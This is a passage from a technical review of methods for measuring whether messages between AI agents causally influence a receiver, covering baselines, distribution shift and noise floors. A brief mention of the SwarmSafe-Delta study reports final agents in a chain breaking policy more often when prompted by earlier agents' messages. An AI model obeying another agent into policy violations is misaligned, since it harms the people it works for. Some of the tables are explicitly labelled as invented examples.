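Here *x* is everything the receiver has seen and done so far, *x′* is the same history without the messages, and *π̄* is an estimate of how the receiver acts on average given *x′*. Training reduces *L*, which widens the gap between how the receiver acts given *x* and *π̄*. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of responding to messages are unhelpful. The incentives are meant to get the agents to start using the channel, so that the ordinary reward can then improve how they use it.

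In one of the researchers' two games, the sender and receiver each see a handwritten digit, and the receiver has to give the sum. In the other, a treasure hunt, one agent can easily find the treasure but never reach it, while its partner can reach it but would have to search several tunnels to find it. The researchers ran each condition 50 times. In the digit game, they counted the runs that did clearly better than is possible without communication. In the treasure hunt, they counted the runs that did better than all of 50 runs without communication.

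| Extra incentive | Successful runs, digit sums | Successful runs, treasure hunt | Mean final reward, treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

With the influence reward, none of the digit runs succeeded.

When training rewards a measure of listening, a high value is weak evidence that the messages matter for the task, because the receiver may have learned to react to messages whether or not this helps. Eccles and colleagues therefore also changed the messages after training. After 100 steps of the treasure hunt, they replaced all further messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated one particular tunnel. The receivers went to that tunnel even when no treasure was there. In a typical run, the receiver took 36.1 steps on average to reach it, compared with 100.6 when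 the messages were left alone. In the best run, the time fell from 85.4 steps to 41.3.

### Information flow and shared files

CIC is close to a special case of a more general quantity. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define the information flow between any two parts of a system whose causal structure is known. For a message and an action it is

$$I(M\to A\mid \hat s) = \sum_{m} p(m\mid\hat s)\sum_{a} p(a\mid\hat m,\hat s)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid\hat m,\hat s)}{\sum_{m'}p(m'\mid\hat s)\,p(a\mid\hat m',\hat s)}$$

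A hat marks a value the experimenter sets. The formula has the same form as CIC, except that the experimenter also sets *s*, the receiver's other inputs. Setting *s* changes the weights on the messages, which matters when two agents share a file.

Suppose the reviewer and coding agent from the earlier case read the same test results in a shared file, and the coding agent always does what the review recommends. One of Ay and Polani's examples has this structure. In the log, the review adds nothing to what the file reveals about the coding agent's action, so the mutual information between the review and the action, given the file, is zero. But if an experimenter keeps the file the same and changes the review, the coding agent follows the review every time, so the information flow from the review to the action is 1 bit, the maximum.

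CIC as Lowe and colleagues calculate it would also be zero here. The reviewer always writes the same message for a given test result, so step 3 gives the alternative message no weight. A CIC of zero can therefore mean that the receiver ignores messages, or only that the sender never varies them in a given situation. Weighting all the messages equally, or by how often the sender uses them overall, avoids the problem. The coding agent in this example listens to every review even though CIC is zero, so a high CIC is not necessary for positive listening, contrary to Lazaridou and Baroni's report that it is both necessary and sufficient. Unvarying messages don't explain the low CIC values in the matrix games, because the senders there did vary their messages within a game.

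In a second version of the example, the receiver follows the review when the review and the file agree, and acts at random when they conflict. The flow is 0.31 bits, although the log is the same as before. To separate the effect of the review from that of the file, the experimenter has to create a conflict that never occurred in normal operation, and the result depends partly on how the receiver handles conflicts.

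Ay and Polani make a similar point about transfer entropy, the measure that Goodall and colleagues adapted to language. In their example, two agents alternate between 0 and 1, always in opposite states. Either each agent copies the other's last state, or each flips its own and ignores the other. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases, but information flow is 1 bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't.

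The shared file is an example of a back-door path, which connects the message to the action through a common cause, here the test results. Replacing the text of the review blocks this path, but comparing runs in which the reviewer happened to write different things does not, even if the researcher generates the runs on purpose.

Lowe and colleagues warn that the calculation must hold fixed everything else that can affect the receiver's action. That was easy in their one-round games. Jaques and colleagues also had to hold fixed the receiver's internal memory, which can carry over the effects of earlier events. They could do this because they had built the networks and could store every input. An agent that searches the web or calls a tool between messages is harder to restore to the same state.

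A different problem arises if the sender itself writes to the shared file. Suppose the reviewer sends its comment and also adds a failing test to the project. If the experimenter replaces only the comment, the coding agent can still find the bug from the test, and the reviewer will seem to have had little influence. If the experimenter reruns the reviewer with other instructions, both the comment and the test may change, and the experimenter may attribute the test's effect to the comment. Zhang and Emu therefore require the message to be the only path between the agents that changes.

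A cleaner way to meet this requirement is to give the agents no shared information. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with models that exchange internal states. One agent asks for an entry in a table that only the other agent has. The experimenters swap the entry without changing anything the first agent was given. If the first agent's answer changes to match the new entry, the information can only have come through the channel. Most working systems share files for good reasons, though, so their designers can't easily copy this arrangement.

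### Sampled messages and counted answers

A language model can produce too many different messages to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 fragments. Lowe and colleagues suggested testing a small sample of messages from the sender instead. The result then applies only to the kind of messages in the sample, and how to choose them is a separate question.

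Zhang and Emu tried four messages about other problems in place of each real one. They compared the receiver's predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two sets of probabilities is from their average. For two equally weighted messages this equals CIC, so it would again be 0.08 nats in the robot example.

With Qwen3-8B, the larger of their two models, swapping the message changed the receiver's first word fragment much less than removing the message did. This suggests that the presence effect was larger than the content effect, at least at that point in the reply. But the size of these changes predicted accuracy poorly. On competition mathematics, messages improved the results even in some runs where the first fragment hardly changed. The first fragment may have been a poor predictor because the receivers reasoned at length before they answered.

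Measuring the answer itself is more direct. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) keeps the task and earlier conversation fixed, reruns the recipient with a changed message, and compares the log probabilities the recipient assigns to each candidate answer. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* scores the same decision under seven versions of the current message, including no message, unrelated text, and the recipient's own words attributed to its partner.

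Many commercial models don't provide their output probabilities, so the experimenter has to estimate them by running the receiver repeatedly and counting its answers. Those answers can differ by chance even when the message stays the same. Suppose that in a lifting job, changing the message raises the receiver's probability of going left from 0.3 to 0.7. One run with each message will produce different actions 58% of the time, but two runs with the same message will also produce different actions 42% of the time. Only the excess, 16 percentage points, is evidence that the message influenced the receiver.

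Estimating CIC from counts does not remove the problem, because random variation makes the receiver's behaviour look different after different messages. Suppose a receiver ignores all messages and says yes half the time. With ten runs for each of two messages, its estimated CIC will average roughly 0.03 nats, about a third of the value for the robots.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) counts the actions of the last agent in a chain. The experiment generates the earlier agents' work once and keeps it fixed. The last agent then gets the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format, and selects one of three actions. In teams of four, on tasks that the last agent could complete safely without help, it broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message and 5.0% with the placebo.

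A difference between two rates can hide influence, as a pooled log can. If a message caused violations in some tasks and prevented as many in others, the rates would be equal and the message would seem to have no effect. In Zhu's exploratory analyses, the effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended a check or immediate action. To detect influence in both directions, an experimenter has to compare the answers within each task before averaging, as CIC does.

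### Effects that appear many steps later

The basic form of CIC covers only the receiver's next action. Eccles and colleagues extended it to the effect of all earlier messages on the current action:

$$CIC(x_t) = H(a_t\mid x'_t) - H(a_t\mid x_t)$$

The difference measures how much knowing the messages, in addition to the rest of the receiver's history, reduces uncertainty about its action. They estimate it by training a second predictor on histories with the messages blanked out. As in the shared-file example, this version misses some influence, because a message that the receiver's own observations fully predict will score zero. It also misses influence that is already reflected in the rest of the history. If an early message sent the receiver into a tunnel, the receiver's position there may be enough to predict every later step, in which case the message adds no information.

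To include such effects, the experimenter has to change the message and let the rest of the episode run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for agents built on language models. It resamples one step from the same model, reruns everything after it, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Each replay takes as much computation as the rest of the task. Every later step is also resampled, so a single pair of runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the message.

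If later messages change too, an experiment measures the effect of the whole exchange that follows, not of one message. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) isolates a single message in a game where the sender gets an echo of what the receiver got. The experimenters garble one message, so that the sender can notice the error in the echo and correct it in its next message. They then intervene only on the receiver's copy of that correction, which they deliver as written, delete, or replace with the message the same sender sent at the same step of the next episode. The sender's memory and its own record of the exchange stay the same. Scoring starts at the first step the correction could affect. Silencing the sender for the rest of the episode would have been simpler, but it would have measured the combined value of all its later messages.

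Even then, the sender may repeat the content. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) examines this problem in the written reasoning of single models, which may restate a step after an experimenter removes it. Similarly, a reviewer whose comment never arrives can see that the loop is unchanged and report the bug again in the next round. The final program would then be correct with or without the original comment, even though the coding agent needed the reviewer to find the bug.

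## Choosing what to put in place of the real message

To measure the effect of a message, an experimenter has to compare it with something else, even if that is only silence. Each replacement removes something different along with the content, so the same message can have several different effects. Suppose the coding agent fixes the faulty billing loop in 80% of runs after the real review, and an experimenter then tries seven replacements, with these invented results:

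| What the coding agent receives | Loop fixed |
|---|---|
| The real review | 80% |
| No message | 30% |
| Random tokens | 20% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 40% |
| A review of another program | 50% |
| A review it wrote itself | 75% |
| The bare verdict that the loop is wrong | 65% |
| The same review, but concluding that the loop is correct | 10% |

The review adds 50 points compared with no message, 30 compared with a review of another program, and 5 compared with the agent's own review. All three figures can be correct because each uses a different baseline.

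### Silence, noise and filler

Removing the message measures the total effect of receiving it, including any benefit from the second look that a review prompts. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the reviewer. But the experimenter should remove only the message and still give the agent its chance to revise. Otherwise, the measured effect of the message will wrongly include the benefit of extra thinking.

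Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Final Accuracy* by giving the receiver a chance to revise in every condition. They paired instances of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had already answered medical exam questions independently. In 116 cases, the receiver started with a wrong answer and its partner with the right one. With no message from the partner, the receiver still corrected itself in 8 of these cases.

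Sending no message can also change how much an agent does. In Zhu's teams of four, the last agent broke a policy in 1.0% of cases with no message and 5.0% with neutral filler. Zhu notes that hiding the message may also lower the number of tasks completed. An agent that takes no action doesn't break any policies, so the lower violation rate isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement.

Replacing a message with random tokens, the word fragments that language models read, keeps its length but destroys its meaning. Random tokens are also unlike anything the receiver normally gets, so a change in behaviour may only reflect confusion. They are more useful for checking the set-up. If even random input has no effect, the replacement is probably not reaching the receiver. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran this check on agents that pass on internal states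 instead of text. Replacing those states with random numbers of the same mean and spread reduced accuracy almost to zero on every standard benchmark they used. The receivers were clearly reading the channel, so a fault in the set-up could not explain why some other replacements made little difference.

Neutral filler is readable but irrelevant text that keeps the real message's length, position and sender label. Filler that is really neutral is hard to find. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used simple truths such as "The sky is blue. Grass is green." and estimated the chance that a player would change its choice from one round to the next. For one model, Granite 3.3 8B, this chance was almost the same with the partner's real message as with no message, but filler presented as the partner's message raised it by 10.92 points. The real message therefore seems to have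 no effect when compared with no message, but to lower the chance by about 10 points when compared with filler.

The label caused much of the problem. When the experimenters introduced the same sentences as unrelated text, the chance fell by 2.42 points instead of rising. A partner who announces the colour of the sky just before a move is behaving strangely, and the player may respond to the strangeness. Filler is a reasonable choice for checking whether length or formatting matters, but it is worth trying more than one version and also running a silent condition.

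### A message written for another question

A real message about a different question keeps the sender's style, the usual format and any general advice, and loses only the match to the current question. It is therefore the best comparison for the content effect, and the one to use when someone claims that the receiver benefited from the content of a particular message.

Cheng and colleagues shuffle the messages within a batch of questions so that no question keeps its own message. The receivers as a group still get exactly the same set of messages, so a difference in accuracy can't come from badly formed or unusual messages. Replacements from a different type of task wouldn't rule out that explanation.

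Pairing a message with a question it wasn't written for still creates an unusual input. A coding agent can easily see that a review discusses someone else's variables and ignore it, so an irrelevant review may affect it less than a real one. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore match irrelevant messages used as controls to real messages by how often they change the answer.

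A replacement message with the wrong content can also mislead the receiver. Cheng and colleagues built a lookup test in which the sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 100% with the real message and about 24% with a message from a list that couldn't answer the question. With a message from another example it scored only 11%, because about 64% of its answers were the correct choice for that other example. The 89-point difference between the real message and the one from another example therefore includes the harm done by the wrong message as well as the help from the right one.

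The opposite error can occur in multiple-choice tests, because a message about another question sometimes gives the right letter by luck. In Cheng and colleagues' science questions, the correct letter was the same for both questions in 26.4% of cases, while in the open-ended arithmetic problems the answers matched in only 1.4%.

### A message from the receiver to itself

An experimenter can test whether the receiver needed another agent by having the receiver write the message itself, in the same format and with the same amount of computation. This controls for the extra thinking, which replacing the message with silence does not. Use of this comparison is appropriate when deciding whether a second agent is worth adding.

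When the substitute is a message the recipient wrote itself, the result depends on how similar the agents are. If the same model plays both roles with the same information, the two messages may be nearly interchangeable, and a small difference in their effects is weak evidence about what a better-informed sender could contribute. The result also depends on how the message is labeled. In the *Cheap Talk* experiment, a partner's message lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's chance of switching by 12.94 points, and the model's own message lowered it by 13.13 points when the experimenters attributed it to the partner. When they presented the partner's message as the model's own earlier message, the reduction was only 4.38 points. A self-written message should therefore carry the same label as the real one. Otherwise, a difference in their effects could come from the label rather than from who wrote the message.

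### The bare answer and the reversed conclusion

A bare answer leaves out the reasoning and keeps the conclusion. Comparing it with the full message measures what the reasoning adds, which matters when agents are supposed to be persuading each other with arguments and may just be deferring or counting votes. Li and colleagues in *Beyond Final Accuracy* made this comparison with the medical questions:

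| What the receiver gets | Ends up right, after starting wrong with a right partner | Stays right, with a wrong partner |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 of 116 | 114 of 116 |
| The partner's answer only | 45 of 116 | 93 of 116 |
| The partner's reasoning and answer | 93 of 116 | 49 of 116 |

The reasoning had a large effect, but it helped both wrong and right partners persuade the receiver. The full message was also longer than the bare answer, so some of the effect could come from length. Padding the bare answer with filler would help check this.

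Reversing the conclusion tests whether the receiver's decision follows the recommendation. In the invented example, the agent fixes the loop in 80% of runs after the real review and 10% after the reversed one, so it is clearly using the review. The 70-point difference overstates how much the real review helps, because the real review raises the rate by 50 points compared with sending no review, and the reversed one lowers it by 20.

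If the experimenter changes only the last sentence, the reasoning will contradict the conclusion, and the receiver may reject the message as incoherent. If the experimenter rewrites the reasoning too, the new argument may be less convincing than the original. A receiver that can check the loop may also reject a false review while still making good use of true ones, so the test is most informative when the receiver can't easily verify the conclusion. Zhu used a related method in a follow-up, replacing the message with either a recommendation known to be safe or a directly risky one.

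### Why blanking a channel can break the receiver

A neural network may behave erratically when it gets input unlike what it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Lowe and colleagues warn that trained agents may fail when an experimenter sets their messages to zero, even if the messages contained no useful information.

Replacing a message with zeros can change what the recipient does even when swapping it for another message would not. Suppose part of the recipient's network triggers a useful behaviour whenever its inputs add up to more than 3. The state of the game contributes between −1 and 1, and each of the four possible messages contributes 5. The total is always between 4 and 6, so the behaviour occurs whichever message is sent. If an experimenter replaces the message with zeros, the total falls to between −1 and 1 and the behaviour stops. The network has come to depend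 on a constant input that carries no information, yet it would meet Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening, which compares a message with an empty one.

Cheng and colleagues observed something similar in language models. As a model reads text, it stores a set of numbers for each token at each layer, known as its key-value cache, and consults them when it writes. In LatentMAS, the main system they studied, the receiver gets the sender's cache in front of its own. Each percentage below is an average over five runs on the same 500 questions:

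| Model and test | No cache from sender | Real cache | Another question's cache | All zeros | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam | 64.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, school mathematics | not run | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Mistral-Nemo did about as well on mathematics problems with a cache from another question as with the right one, but blanking the cache lowered its score by 78 points. An experimenter who only blanked the cache would wrongly conclude that the sender's message had raised the score by that much. Blanking hardly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same problems, so the risk of being misled by it varies from model to model.

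On the medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points. The condition with no cache at all helps divide up this loss. The zeros themselves caused about 3.7 points of it, since the receiver did better with nothing in front of its own cache. Another 10.6 points came from losing the benefit of having any real cache, and 0.4 from losing the benefit of having the right one (90% interval −1.3 to 2.1). Some of the 10.6 points were due to answer format. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read, compared with 34 when the receiver had the real cache.

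Blanking a message can even make a channel look useful when no specific information seems to get through. Cheng and colleagues ran their lookup test on Cache-to-Cache, which uses an extra trained network to translate one model's cache for another. It scored about 23% with the real message, 23% with another example's message and 6% with zeros. The real message did no better than guessing, but comparing it only with zeros would suggest a gain of 17 points.

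Sometimes the real message is itself an unfamiliar input. In a side experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a critic model reviewed 200 draft answers. With nothing added, it corrected one more answer than it spoiled. With another model's judgement inserted as 16 hidden vectors, it spoiled 36 more than it corrected. The net loss was 46 both when judgements were shuffled between questions and when random tokens were used instead. The message changed the critic's behaviour a great deal, but mostly because inserting anything in that form disrupted it.

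One of the two main remedies is to replace the real message with a realistic one, such as a message about another question, which tests the agents as they are. These replacements are easy to produce, but they can mislead the receiver, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

The other remedy is to train new agents without a channel, so that silence is normal for them and doesn't itself make them fail. Lowe and colleagues consider it sufficient evidence of communication if agents earn a higher reward with a channel than without one, though they point out that the lack of a higher reward proves little. Agents without a channel may learn a fixed convention, such as always meeting on the left, and do just as well as agents that rely on messages. Retraining therefore shows whether agents can manage without messages, not whether a particular trained pair uses them. The scrambled-message training described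 earlier is a compromise, because the receiver keeps getting ordinary symbols that carry no information.

Few experimenters can afford to retrain a large language model. For models that exchange text, leaving the message out is also less risky, since prompts without a message from another agent are ordinary. The rest of the prompt still has to make sense, though, because an instruction to consider the reviewer's comments, followed by a blank space, is itself a small distribution shift.

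### Separating presence from content

Zhang and Emu's audit of LatentMAS, from July 2026, brings several of these comparisons together. They used four message settings: no message, the real message, a message about another problem from the same test, and a message the receiver wrote itself with the same computation. From these they calculated five measures:

| Measure | What they compare | What it tests |
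|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The real message and whether the sender's own answer was correct | Whether the message encodes information about the sender |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with none | Whether the message changes the predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with another problem's | Whether it matters which problem the message is about |
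| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and with another problem's | Whether the right content improves the result |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and with the receiver's own | Whether a separate agent improves the result |

The content-attributable gain is the content effect on accuracy. It is one of two parts of the overall effect. If *U* is the average accuracy in each setting, then

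$$U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{none}}=\big(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}}\big)+\big(U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The first part is the effect that remains when the message is about another problem, and the second is the effect of the real message's content. The equation is always true because it only adds and subtracts the same number, but whether the parts mean anything depends on how good a control the message about another problem is.

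Zhang and Emu tested two sizes of Qwen3 on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). For each problem they tried four messages from other problems and averaged the results. The effects are in percentage points:

| Model | Test | Problems | Runs per problem | Overall effect | Kept with another problem's message | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
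| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

With the smaller model on GSM8K, the overall effect of −1.00 is made up of two much larger parts that point in opposite directions, and both of their 95% intervals exclude zero. Someone who looked only at the overall effect would think the message did almost nothing.

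The split still leaves two readings of the GSM8K result, because both would produce the same scores. Any message may lower the receiver's score by about six points, with the right content restoring most of them. Or a message about the wrong problem may mislead the receiver, while the right message does little. Cheng and colleagues' results for the same model and test help somewhat. Compared with no cache, a blank cache lowered the model's score by only 0.36 points, while another problem's cache lowered it by 3.12. Occupying the channel was therefore not enough to cause the 3.12-point loss, and something in the other problem's cache must have contributed.

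Many of the other estimates are too uncertain to interpret individually. The intervals for ARC-Challenge include zero, as does the interval for the content effect of 1.88 points on MATH-500. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no effect. Zhang and Emu had decided to treat effects within one point of zero as negligible, but none of the GSM8K or MATH-500 intervals for the content effect or the self-substitution gap fell entirely within that range.

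Cheng and colleagues published a larger audit a month later, with 500 problems and five runs per condition. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, they also found that a message from another problem lowered accuracy and that the right content partly restored it. Their content effect was only 1.52 points (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96) for that model and 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) for Qwen3-8B. The negative content effect that Zhang and Emu found for the larger model is therefore probably noise, though the two teams used different sets of problems. Cheng and colleagues' intervals are narrow partly because they cover only random variation in the receiver's answers, not variation from the choice of problems.

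Qwen3-8B scored 100% on the lookup test, where only the sender had the information, so the small effects on the benchmarks also don't mean that the receivers can't read the messages. On the benchmarks, the receiver saw the whole question and could usually solve it alone.

### Why useful content may not need a second agent

Zhang and Emu divide the content effect in a similar way:

$$U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{other}}=\big(U_{\text{self}}-U_{\text{other}}\big)+\big(U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{self}}\big)$$

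The first part is the gain from a message that the receiver writes itself about the right problem. The second part, the self-substitution gap, is what the separate agent adds. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the content effect of 5.17 points is the sum of a 7.17-point gain from the receiver's own message and a self-substitution gap of −2.00 points, so there is no sign that the second agent added anything.

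This is not surprising in LatentMAS, where the agents are copies of one model and see the same problem, so the sender's message is mostly work the receiver could have done itself. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* supports this explanation. It analyzes a four-agent system that also passes on internal states. The states contained information about whether an answer was correct, but the states of a single agent working alone contained just as much. The agents' states were also highly redundant with one another, even though an agent's role could nearly always be identified from them.

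The results on competition mathematics were different. For Qwen3-4B, the gap favoured the separate sender by 6.67 points, with an interval that includes zero. For Qwen3-8B, it was 10.00 points (interval 2.50 to 20.00), even though the content effect was only 1.88. The receiver therefore scored about eight points lower with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's messages about other problems, and no higher than with no message. Zhang and Emu take this as evidence that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. But with 40 problems and one run of each, 10 points is a net difference of four problems, so it would be unwise to rely on the result until somebody repeats the experiment.

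A second agent is easier to justify when it has something the receiver lacks, such as a file, a test result or greater ability. Replacing its message with one the receiver writes itself is a fair test of whether the receiver really lacked it.

### Changing the fact behind the message

When the sender has private information, an experimenter can change that information and let the sender write a new message. The new message reaches a different conclusion without the contradictions that editing the original can introduce. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, from October 2026, uses this method as well as simpler replacements. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and revises it over many steps, instead of writing it from left to right. In the paper's system, each message consists of four short vectors that an agent extracts from its unfinished answer.

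The experimenters used three tasks. In the first, a small model had to follow a chain of two to four facts divided between two agents. The second was the table lookup described earlier, which a larger model called Dream-7B performed. In the third, Dream-7B answered eight-option science questions, each of which depended on two facts, and each agent had one of them. One agent's answer counted as the result in every condition:

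| Task | Examples | No message | Real message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 2,000 | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Table lookup | 1,024 | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 1,000 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

When the experimenters changed a fact that only the sender had, the receiver in the first task changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. In the table task, it gave the matching answer every time. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because a confused receiver might also abandon the right answer but would match the new fact only by chance. In the first task, accuracy stayed near chance when the real message was replaced with a blank one, a random one or one the receiver wrote itself. The receiver's own message couldn't include the missing fact because the receiver had no access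 to it.

On the science questions, the measured effect depended on the replacement. The real message raised accuracy by 8.2 points over silence (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7), but by 34.0 points over another question's message (30.7 to 37.2). Zhang and Emu's equation splits the 8.2 points into a content effect of 34.0 and a loss of 25.8, which is how far the other question's message lowered accuracy below silence. The loss is large because the experimenters chose replacements from questions with a different correct option and had trained the messages to preserve the answer, so each replacement came close to recommending a wrong answer. The 34.0 points are good evidence that the receiver uses the content, but having the channel improves accuracy by 8.2 points.

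That benefit also depends on when the message arrives. In the science task, the agents exchanged messages four times. A single exchange just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, perhaps because each agent had time to work on its own fact first. In the table task, accuracy with a single late exchange was only 10.8%, because the agent with the table needed to be told which entry to look up before it could reply.

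The experimenters kept the language models fixed and used the correct answers to train a separate connection between the agents for each task. For the chain of facts, the training also rewarded a difference between the effects of matching and mismatched messages, which is what the test measures. The results therefore show that a hidden channel can carry specific facts from one agent to another, but not how much agents rely on each other's messages without such training.

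## Running a test and deciding whether a message was ignored

Since a receiver's answers can change by chance, a test needs runs in which nothing changes as well as runs with a different message:

1. Choose the message to test and the behaviour to watch.
2. Save everything else the receiver gets, and use the same copy in every run.
3. Run the receiver at least twice on each task with the original message, to see how often its answer changes by chance.
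4. Run it on the same tasks with each replacement.
5. Compare the answers task by task.
6. Test whether a replacement changes more answers than an identical rerun does.
7. Test separately whether the difference is too small to matter.

The behaviour should be something a program can compare exactly, such as a decision or a multiple-choice answer, because wording varies too much between runs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every rerun at an ordinary level of randomness produced a new text. The experimenter should save the instructions, documents, earlier conversation and tool results, along with the model's version and settings, and check that none of the saved inputs quotes the message.

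### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often the receiver's answer changes when the receiver runs again on identical input. Language models normally choose each word fragment partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most probable fragment, but models behind a commercial interface can still give different answers to the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models judge the same questions repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably came from rounding and from how the provider batches requests.

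Unstable verdicts were also unevenly spread across questions. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini gave them on only 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of those. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests why: variation between runs hardly affected fragments with a probability near 0 or 1, but was significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are least stable when the receiver has no strongly favored answer, so an experimenter should measure the floor on the same tasks as the effect, because easier tasks would give a floor that is too low.

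Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can sometimes eliminate variation between identical runs. Zhang and Emu, for example, got exactly the same output when they repeated a run with an identical configuration. Even then, a trivial change in the input can change a close decision. In the study of drift, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, and in 57% when the researchers perturbed the prompts. A condition that rewords the message without changing its content is therefore worth adding.

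Subtracting the floor from the change rate also requires some care. Suppose that with the real message the receiver gives answer *k* with probability *p_k*, and with the replacement *q_k*. Two runs with the real message differ with probability 1 − Σ*p_k*², and one run of each kind differs with probability 1 − Σ*p_k q_k*. If the receiver says yes 60% of the time with the real message and always says yes with the replacement, these come to 48% and 40%. The replacement seems to have changed fewer answers than chance did, even though the message clearly had an effect. To avoid this, the experimenter can also rerun the replacement condition and subtract the average of the two floors:

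$$\Big(1-\sum_k p_k q_k\Big)-\tfrac12\Big[\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)+\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big)\Big]=\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the message makes no difference to the probabilities, and it can't be negative.

### An invented audit

Suppose one agent at a company checks incoming invoices and sends a note about each to a second agent. The second agent sees the invoice and the note, then approves, queries or rejects the payment. An experimenter tests the notes on 200 invoices. All the figures here are invented.

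For each invoice, the experimenter records the receiver's decision with the real note, then runs the receiver again with the same note, with a note about another invoice, and with no note. Repeated runs with the other invoice's note also differ in 11% of cases, as do repeated runs with no note, so the same noise floor can be used for all the comparisons.

| What the receiver gets on the second run | Decision changed | Changed here but not in the identical rerun | Changed in the identical rerun but not here | Excess over the floor | 95% interval |
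|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same note | 22 (11%) | – | – | – | – |
| Another invoice's note | 30 (15%) | 18 | 10 | 4 points | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| No note | 36 (18%) | 23 | 9 | 7 points | 1.5 to 12.5 |

The intervals come from the invoices on which the two conditions disagree. If *b* decisions change only with the replacement and *c* change only in the identical rerun, out of *n* tasks, then the excess and its standard error are

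$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

and the 95% interval is about *d* ± 1.96 *SE*. An alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* used 10,000 such draws for its science questions.

Removing the note changes more decisions than chance does, so whether a note arrives has some effect on the receiver's decisions. The size of that effect is uncertain, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5 points.

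The result for another invoice's note is inconclusive. Without the identical reruns, an experimenter might report that the content of the notes determined 15% of decisions, when chance alone would account for about 22 of the 30 changes. But the result doesn't show that the receiver ignores what the notes say either, because an audit of this size would miss a true excess of four percentage points about two times in three.

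The detected effect of 7 points and the undetected effect of 4 points may not differ from each other, so the audit doesn't show that the receiver responds to the arrival of a note but not to its content. The 3-point gap also doesn't measure the presence effect, because both rates measure changes from the decision made with the real note. To measure the presence effect, the experimenter would have to compare the decisions made with another invoice's note directly with those made without a note.

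The four points also don't mean that the content affected 4% of the decisions. By the formula above, they could come from 8 invoices on which the note settles the decision, or from 32 on which it moves the chance of approval from 25% to 75%. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to run each invoice many times. The audit also doesn't show whether the notes lead to better decisions.

### Testing for a negligible effect

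Reporting a non-significant difference as "no effect" is one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. More data can rule out effects large enough to matter but, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero.

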